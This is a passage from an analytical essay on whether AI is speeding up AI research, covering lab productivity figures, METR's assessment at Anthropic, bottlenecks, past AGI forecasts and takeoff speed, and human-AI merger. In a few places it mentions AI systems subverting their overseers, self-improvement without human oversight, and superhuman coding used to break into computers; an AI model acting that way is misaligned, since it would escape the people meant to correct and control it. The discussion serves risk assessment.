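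The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, engineers would still be writing 1.6 times as much themselves as they added in 2024, which is hard to believe because they now mostly direct and review. Claude's share is probably higher than measured, because Anthropic's tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other programs generate some of the code not attributed to Claude. However, the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

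OpenAI has published a measure that is closer to research itself, the proportion of tasks its agents complete. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out in September, an AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the picture. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how many tasks agents completed without human help:

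| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends more on the kind of work than on its length. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

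These rates also depend on what researchers delegate. They understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder jobs as the agents get better, and overstate it if researchers learn which jobs agents are good at and keep the rest. Human help also makes a big difference. In the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

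Anthropic has a comparable measure, the share of research work that Claude does under light supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A share like this can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily, because a whole category of work may start to count as lightly supervised once a model is reliable enough for people to stop checking every step.

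By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Very little of the agents' work was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. In April 2026, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so nobody should expect the same gain in training a real model. But the test shows that Claude can outperform people when somebody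 else has set the goal and a computer can measure success.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

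A third test measured judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' choices better only about 20% of the time.

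The two samples together suggest that people still had better judgement than Claude in spring 2026. With win rates of 64% against weak choices and 20% against strong ones, Claude would win more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of a researcher's choices were weak. But its win rate against weak choices rose from 51% to 64% in about five months, so people's advantage may not last.

Anthropic argues that AI may not need great judgement to speed up research. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude does this work well, so a person who only chose directions could steer far more of it than before.

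Epoch AI's analysis of the pace of progress gives reason to doubt that the rare ideas matter so little. On three of four measures of AI ability, it found strong evidence that progress since 2023 has accelerated rather than followed a single steady trend. The best fit came from giving a separate trend to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If one new approach can do that, choosing which approach to pursue could matter as much as how quickly agents carry it out.

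### What outsiders have measured

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, defined as the time the tasks take a person. A model's score is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 3 scored about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored twelve hours a year after that. The last increase amounts to a doubling every four months, compared with every seven months in METR's earlier trend.

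METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at sixteen hours or more, "at the upper end" of what it could measure without writing new tasks. Success on longer tasks is also weaker evidence of research ability than it seems, since a model may solve textbook problems in machine learning and still be unable to improve methods that experts have already worked hard on.

Kapoor and colleagues designed "shadow evaluations" to resemble real research more closely. Scientists grade an AI system's attempts at questions from their own unpublished work, so the system can't have seen the answers and the graders know which parts are hard. The August 2026 essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's list found that agents still can't do open-ended AI research. This is compatible with Anthropic's safety project because the agents there had a score to aim for, while much of research consists of deciding what would count as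 success.

Measuring how much AI speeds up people's work has proved difficult. In a 2025 trial, METR had experienced open-source programmers do real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, and self-reports METR collected later suggested a roughly twofold gain. But the trial is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates, and METR urged caution about the later ones.

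The fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation also appears to be self-reported. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was fourfold. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

### Why a share of tasks is not a speed

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here, because the work AI can't do limits how fast research as a whole can go. The table applies this rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to several shares. It treats each share as a fraction of research time. The companies' figures aren't fractions of time, so the table illustrates the rule but doesn't estimate the companies' actual speed.

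| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 46% | 1.85 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |

Going from 26% to 46% raises the limit by little more than a third, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. A steadily rising share could therefore change the pace of research little for a long time, then a great deal near the end. This makes small effects today weak evidence for the sceptical view that later effects will also be small. A share of 46% is also weak evidence that we are nearly halfway to an explosion, because the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

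Both companies have noticed that the tasks not yet automated are starting to limit how fast they can work. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its staff have more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and says that computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025, but its researchers also had many more chips.

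Some AI work also saves less time than it appears to. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The work was useful, but the company probably would not have assigned someone to it for that long, so it did not move research forward by four years.

Even a reliable figure for how much faster people work would leave a further step to estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's view of that step. Redwood, an AI safety group, guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. Anthropic said a doubling would need a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, which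 Redwood takes to mean about forty times. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, these estimates imply very different results from a true fourfold gain:

| Estimate | Faster work needed to double progress | Progress if people work four times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood reads it | 40 times | 1.3 times |

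### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The alternative is to measure the pace of progress directly and then ask what caused it. METR studied this inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

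METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

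When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Part of the acceleration may also come from the move to reasoning models, since the baseline includes almost a year before Anthropic released its first one.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress has exactly doubled and the causes simply add up, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. For a fourfold gain in researchers' speed, Redwood's estimate also implies 1.8, while Anthropic's implies only 1.3. If the 1.8 figure is right, either Anthropic had underestimated how much faster work speeds up progress, or by October its researchers were working far more than four times as fast. But METR called the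 80% substantially uncertain, and it is too rough to support a firm conclusion.

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) contrasts this with the private version, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

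Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. METR accepts no payment for its work, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic had conflicting interests, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

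Despite these limits, METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research as a whole. It counts against the comparison between AI and electricity, but it doesn't show a runaway process, because the pace could double once and then hold steady. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is worrying, but it is weak evidence about much higher speeds, because bottlenecks can appear after work speeds up. At Anthropic, code review became a bottleneck only after AI had made writing code fast.

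### A useful tool or a closed loop

Many researchers who work on automating AI research were worried about its risks before METR published anything. The author of an interview study reports in the newsletter The Attack Surface that 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed ranked such automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, because AI could improve much faster than people's ability to oversee it. Researchers remain divided on how likely recursive improvement is and when it might happen. The interviews are good evidence that specialists take the danger seriously, but they can't show that an intelligence explosion is likely.

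*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which came from a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was similarly cautious. It found too little evidence to measure the automation of AI research properly or forecast its course. Its authors thought an intelligence explosion would be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and noted that outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. Companies have since released much more, but in October *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described an inside view of their work on self-improving AI as rare.

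Some signs that AI is taking over AI research would be visible without access to a company's methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as chips, and how often AI systems subvert their overseers. If researchers stopped choosing experiments and progress did not slow down, AI would have taken over one of the main jobs people still do.

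Comparing several generations of models also requires a stable measure of ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer published its own record on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. If AI researchers mostly improved that second stage, their models could become much more capable while the loss hardly changed.

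The clearest test of whether AI can improve itself without human help would be to give a model a fixed number of chips for three months to make training more efficient, with nobody choosing problems or judging results. The company running the test would then use the improved methods to train a successor, give it the same task, chips and time, and repeat the process once more. If progress stopped without people, AI would be a useful tool that still depended on them. If the three models improved efficiency by 20%, 14% and 10%, AI could continue the research alone, but with shrinking gains. If they improved it by 20%, 24% and 29%, each improvement would be helping to produce a larger one.

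No company has published such a result. Anthropic's safety project comes closest, but people set its goal, and it produced no successor that could repeat the work. A full-scale test would also require a company to let AI improve itself without human oversight, which Kaplan says "we must avoid". Companies could run the test on small models under close watch, but the methods that Anthropic's agents found did not transfer cleanly to large models, so if self-improvement stalled in small models, that would be limited reassurance about large ones.

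## The forecasts and how they have fared

Until somebody runs such a test, we have to rely on forecasts of when machines will overtake people. Researchers have been making these forecasts for sixty years, and several of the predicted dates have already passed.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Method | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not before 2000 | Personal judgement, including a guess at the cost | Wrong |
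| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Human-like machines around 2010 | Computing power compared with the brain's | The computers arrived, but the machines did not |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Trend in hardware | Four years left |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1999 | A self-improving "seed AI" by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target for his own project | Missed |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | Computing per dollar compared with the brain's | He still holds to both dates |
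| Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 | Computing needed for training, estimated from biology | She moved the date to 2040 in 2022 |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Trends in coding ability and a model of automated research | Somewhat behind schedule in August |

"Transformative" AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

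Yudkowsky came to think that naming years did more harm than good, though he did not stop entirely. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". His judgement is hard to score when he gives no dates, but people can check his claim that Cotra's dates were too late.

### Computers against brains

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra used versions of the same method. They estimated how much computing the brain does, worked out when computers would offer a comparable amount, and expected human-level AI at about that time.

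Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs 10 trillion operations per second by scaling up from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and they reached it in 2008. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was two thousand times higher, and he required that much computing to cost only $1,000. These two choices help explain why his date for human-level AI is nearly twenty years later than Moravec's.

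Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computing it would take to *train* a human-level system. She averaged several estimates. Some started from the human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would need to plan, from seconds to years. The highest, 10^45 operations, covered the computing done by all animal brains throughout evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Open Philanthropy was probably the largest funder of work on AI risk, so people who feared misaligned AI were planning with a method Kurzweil also used.

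Yudkowsky thought the method was useless for predicting dates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they would need given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they know little about the second and almost nothing about the third, and a large error in any of them ruins the prediction. Moravec predicted the available computing almost exactly and still got the date of AGI wrong.

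The amount of computing the brain uses can't establish how much AGI would need. Most neurons fire well under 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, whereas a chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another. A skilled designer might therefore need much less computing than the brain uses, while researchers who don't understand what they are building might need far more.

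By 2026, observers could see where Cotra's calculation had gone wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that she did well on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs and adjusted its figure downwards. She acknowledged spending less time on this than on any other part of the model.

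Effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, where her model and a later version of it by Tom Davidson had implied 3.6. Alexander estimates that it must grow by about twelve factors of ten, which would take almost 22 years at the implied rate and less than 12 at the actual one. Underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of ten would change the forecast by only one or two years. Correcting the growth rates in Davidson's model moves its median date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

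Alexander concludes that the method was mostly sound and that one bad number made its result wrong. He adds that Yudkowsky had expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and that none has appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes both points. It argues that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they improved AI without the usual growth in computing used for training. GPT-5 took only about twice as much computing to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. The paper also argues that the use of nematode counts in the method should have made people suspicious of the rest of it.

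Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were probably too late and that one poorly understood factor could ruin the forecast. But the factor that ruined it was measurable, and he had given little reason to expect that. The corrected date of 2030 is weak support for the method, because AGI hasn't arrived and many people in the field already believed in that date at the time of the correction.

### Kurzweil's score

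In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, which gave him a success rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, into 172 statements. He wanted a score from people with no stake in the answer, so he asked volunteers to rate the statements on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Their ratings were divided roughly evenly between true and false. Armstrong thought this was pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

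He repeated the exercise for the same book's predictions about 2019, using 105 statements and ratings returned by 34 volunteers. The results were considerably worse, and more than half of the ratings were outright "false". Kurzweil might reply that many of the predicted developments were merely late, which is a fair defence of the general direction of his forecasts but not of the dates he is famous for.

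The difference between 86% and about half comes partly from how Kurzweil words his forecasts. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) said that by 2009 computers would "disappear" into glasses and contact lenses that write images onto the retina, fast wireless connections would be everywhere, and going to a website would mean entering a virtual world. A generous judge could credit the forecast by pointing to smartphones and mobile internet, but a strict one would mark it wrong because people in 2009 visited websites by looking at a screen.

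The same remarks suggest that his method works best for computing. He was broadly right that computers would get smaller, cheaper and better connected. But he also expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and it wasn't. He now expects medicine to reach that point in the early 2030s, about two decades later than he predicted then. His economic forecasts did no better. He argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found no obvious increase in growth between 2002 and 2024.

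This record supports his forecast for 2029 better than his forecast for 2045. Human-level AI depends mainly on computing, which he has forecast well, but the merger also requires putting machines into living brains. In 2002 he expected billions of nanobots in people's brains by 2029, which now looks hopeless.

*Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), which a Croatian newspaper reprinted in November from Popular Mechanics, reports that Kurzweil stands by both dates and expects people to expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying a billionfold by the same year. The thousandfold difference is ten doublings, or about seven years of growth on his own curve, so 2045 is a less precise forecast than it sounds.

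### AI 2027 and the forecasts of the past two years

Forecasters who fear misaligned AI have mostly stopped comparing computers with brains and now extend trends in what AI can do. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Its authors thought this course of events especially likely, which isn't the same as a median forecast. One of them, Eli Lifland, gave even odds that AI would outperform the best human programmers by 2030.

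The scenario is detailed enough for its authors to check it against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70% to 90%. The scenario correctly predicted widespread automation of coding in early 2026. It was wrong that China would merge its AI projects into a single national effort by mid-2026, and probably wrong that the leading American company would by then be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff.

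In August, Daniel Kokotajlo also used a simple model to forecast when a company would rather dismiss all its programmers than give up AI for coding. He guessed that AI had made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that the milestone would come at twenty times normal speed. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If AI had made coding only 20% faster, which is near the top of the range from a METR study he cites, the same calculation would give May 2029. Two other methods, which used the length of tasks AI can do and AI companies' revenue, produced similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods.

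Kokotajlo's dates have moved a lot in a short time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought his median for the coding milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to replace human *researchers* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

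The forecast changed because of METR's study of Anthropic. The forecasters calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Changing a forecast in response to surprising evidence is reasonable. But METR was very unsure how much of the acceleration came from AI, so a forecast that moves this far because of one study could easily move back.

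Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with eighteen months of events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world affairs, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

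| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
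| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | By November 2026, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but he gave the mathematics result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thinks he was wrong partly because he assumed that progress, which had been faster since 2024, might slow to the older trend. He also treated equal gains in test scores as equally hard, when going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

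These failures are less independent than they appear in the table. AI began improving faster in 2024, which would have raised scores in mathematics and programming together, so one large mistake may have affected many of the forecasts. Forecasters could also easily overcorrect. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

A different selection of forecasts gives almost the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. It had settled five by August, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

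The two records are compatible, because Todd looked mainly at what AI can do, while several of the Ledger's failed forecasts were about jobs. Todd also says that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. So the evidence of the past two years favours early dates for AI's abilities and later ones for its economic effects, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

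### Quiggin's dissent

The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, doubts that cheaper computing will transform the economy soon. In his subtitle, he jokes that superhuman AI is twenty years away, "like fusion power", a reference to forecasts that never come true. Most of the post is a review of *The Singularity Is Near* that he wrote in 2005 and thinks still applies.

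The original, *Singularity draft review* (2005), accepts that computing will keep getting cheaper and asks how much more of it people will buy. If the price halves and people buy 41% more computing, total spending on it falls by 29%, and computing becomes a smaller part of the economy even as it improves. If they buy 183% more, spending rises by 41%, and if this continues, computing takes over one industry after another. Economists call how strongly purchases respond to price the elasticity of demand. If it is below one, computing ends up almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If it is above one, a growing part of the economy speeds up to the pace of Moore's law, as communications did around 1990, when annual progress jumped from 4 or 5% to 70%.

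Steady growth continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. In 2005 he was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out a huge acceleration. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), posted on 29 November, he thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others unchanged. In that case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He added that "no one can tell for sure".

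This objection is stronger against Kurzweil's economics than against his date for human-level AI. It also does little to reassure people who fear misaligned AI, because coding is the skill an AI would use both to improve itself and to break into other people's computers. An AI could be superhuman at coding while most of the economy was still growing at 3% a year.

### The years after human-level AI

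Kurzweil puts sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, far more than most alignment scenarios do. In *AI 2027*, less than a year passes between automated coding and superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. According to a summary on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The shortest gaps are in fiction. In most of Vinge's stories, AI becomes godlike almost instantly once it passes a threshold, as Smith (2026) notes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

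Part of the difference arises because the two sides are dating different events. On the curve that Kurzweil fitted to past computers, $1,000 buys ten times as much computing by about 2032 as it does in 2029, when he expects human-level AI. It buys a thousand times as much by 2037 and two million times as much by 2045. His singularity is therefore roughly the point where computing per dollar has grown a millionfold since human-level AI. A machine could outwit its makers long before that. If computing power is any guide to ability, his curve implies that machines would be far ahead of people perhaps three to eight years after 2029. That is still longer than most alignment scenarios allow, but much shorter than the sixteen years between 2029 and his singularity.

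The length of the gap determines how many mistakes people can correct while AI is still near their own level. Suppose it takes eighteen months to notice a serious flaw, find its cause, change the training and confirm that the change worked. A sixteen-year gap leaves time for ten such rounds in sequence, a three-year gap for two, and a nine-month gap for none. AI could speed up this work too, but only if people can trust its safety research while they are still finding out whether the AI is trustworthy.

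Governments need time too. In sixteen years, the United States would hold four presidential elections, and regulators could see how their first rules had worked before writing the next ones. In nine months, people would have to rely on the laws and safety methods they already had. The gap therefore matters more than the first date in one respect. A late first date gives people longer to prepare for systems they have never seen, whereas a long gap lets them study the systems themselves. But they could also spend those years becoming too dependent on AI to switch it off, as Christiano feared.

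In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the training that each new AI system needs, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the authors, Brendan Halstead, also added a minimum of six months to a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model might have missed. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the model gave. Lifland's main reason was that AI would also automate hardware design and production. The sizes of these adjustments are guesses, and nobody has observed a takeoff that could test them.

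### What a correct date would show

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted it thirty years in advance, when, according to Orf, experts expected it to take a century or more. That would be impressive, and strong evidence for his belief that growth in computing largely determines when AI reaches human level. It would also be strong evidence against critics such as Allen and Greaves, who thought that slow progress in brain science would delay the software.

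If human-level AI arrived by 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, that would not show that he was right about anything after that date. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion also expect human-level AI at about that time, so its arrival would not settle whether a smooth curve or a sudden acceleration comes next. Nor would it show whether the machines share human values. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Moravec's forecast of strong AI in 2010. He said it could have come true even though, in his view, the argument for that date was completely broken.

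Luck is also hard to rule out. The dates in the first table run from 2000 to 2052, so somebody will probably be right if human-level AI arrives in the first half of this century. Kurzweil deserves more credit than a lucky guesser because he published his method and kept to his date. But he also published many other dated predictions, and the volunteers' ratings of them give little reason to trust a date just because it is his.

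Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, but this is little evidence against his argument about what such a machine would do, which never depended on building one before 2000. Moravec's failed forecast is more informative because computers did reach his estimate of the brain's computing power on time. Human-like intelligence did not follow, so that much computing power was not enough to produce it, at least with the methods people had in 2010.

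## Whether people would merge with AI, and whether intelligence brings good values

Kurzweil answers the fear that superhuman machines will pursue their own goals by saying that the machines will be part of us. This is reassuring only if people merge with AI before separate machines surpass them, and if human aims survive the merger. If people merge too late, the outcome depends on what the separate machines value. Some optimists then rely on a different claim, that greater intelligence tends to bring better values.

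### Whether people would join in time

In a talk that the website Edge published in 2001, Kurzweil said machine intelligence would work at billions of places in the brain, not just through "one thin pipe" between the brain and a computer. A person has about a hundred trillion connections between neurons, and he expected to multiply that number by a million. He thought the process had already begun in medicine, with cochlear implants for deaf people and brain implants for Parkinson's disease.

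Today's brain implants still transmit information slowly. By September 2025, twelve people had a device from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. It has 1,024 electrodes and lets people with paralysis control a computer. In 2024 its first user moved a cursor at about eight bits per second, a measure of how quickly and accurately he could select targets on a screen. Neuralink's engineers managed about ten with an ordinary mouse. Research implants that decode attempted speech have reached 60 to 80 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. These are enormous gains for someone who can't move or speak, but anyone else would undergo brain surgery only to control a cursor slightly less well than with a mouse.

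The number of users has grown since then, but the technology is still very far from Kurzweil's goal. He puts the number of neurons at 100 billion, so going from 1,024 electrodes to one per neuron would take between 26 and 27 doublings. For thinking to be mostly non-biological by the end of the 2030s, as he predicts, the number of electrodes would have to double about every six months. Kurzweil may not need a connection to every neuron, but even one for every thousand would require a doubling every nine or ten months. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s.

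AI that is not connected to a human brain is already improving at about that pace. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

People who worry about alignment have long expected superhuman intelligence to come first from machines alone, although Vinge had thought that amplifying human intelligence would be easier. In a 2008 chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky compared enhancing humans to turning a living bird into a jumbo jet through small improvements, each of them profitable, without killing the bird. Building a jumbo jet from scratch is hard, but easier than that. Developers can copy an AI, take it apart and abandon a version that fails, none of which surgeons can do with a patient.

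Kurzweil's own talk helps explain why the machine has the advantage. He said that a human-level machine could get a twenty-year education in a few weeks or days and then share what it had learned with other machines, whereas he couldn't download his knowledge of French to anyone. He presented these as abilities that people would gain by merging, but until they merge, only the machines have them.

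Bostrom objected that a faster connection would not help much. The eye already sends nearly ten million bits a second to the brain, which has a large visual cortex to make sense of them. People are limited by how fast they can understand things. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a UK AISI report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), describes tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in which 153 of 200 runs reached a limit of a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. That is roughly 750,000 words, which would take someone more than fifty hours to read. Sending those words to the brain faster would be little use if the person still needed fifty hours to understand them.

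Kurzweil can answer that he wants to add thinking as well as bandwidth, so that the machine parts would do some of the understanding. This meets Bostrom's objection, but it requires far more than a faster connection between brain and computer, and the person would be relying on the machine parts to judge what matters.

He also replies that merging doesn't require surgery. In 2001 he said that people were already merging with their technology at some level, because it was "in our pockets". On this view, someone who works through a problem with an AI model has extended her mind, much as she would with a notebook, and it hardly matters that the model is outside her skull.

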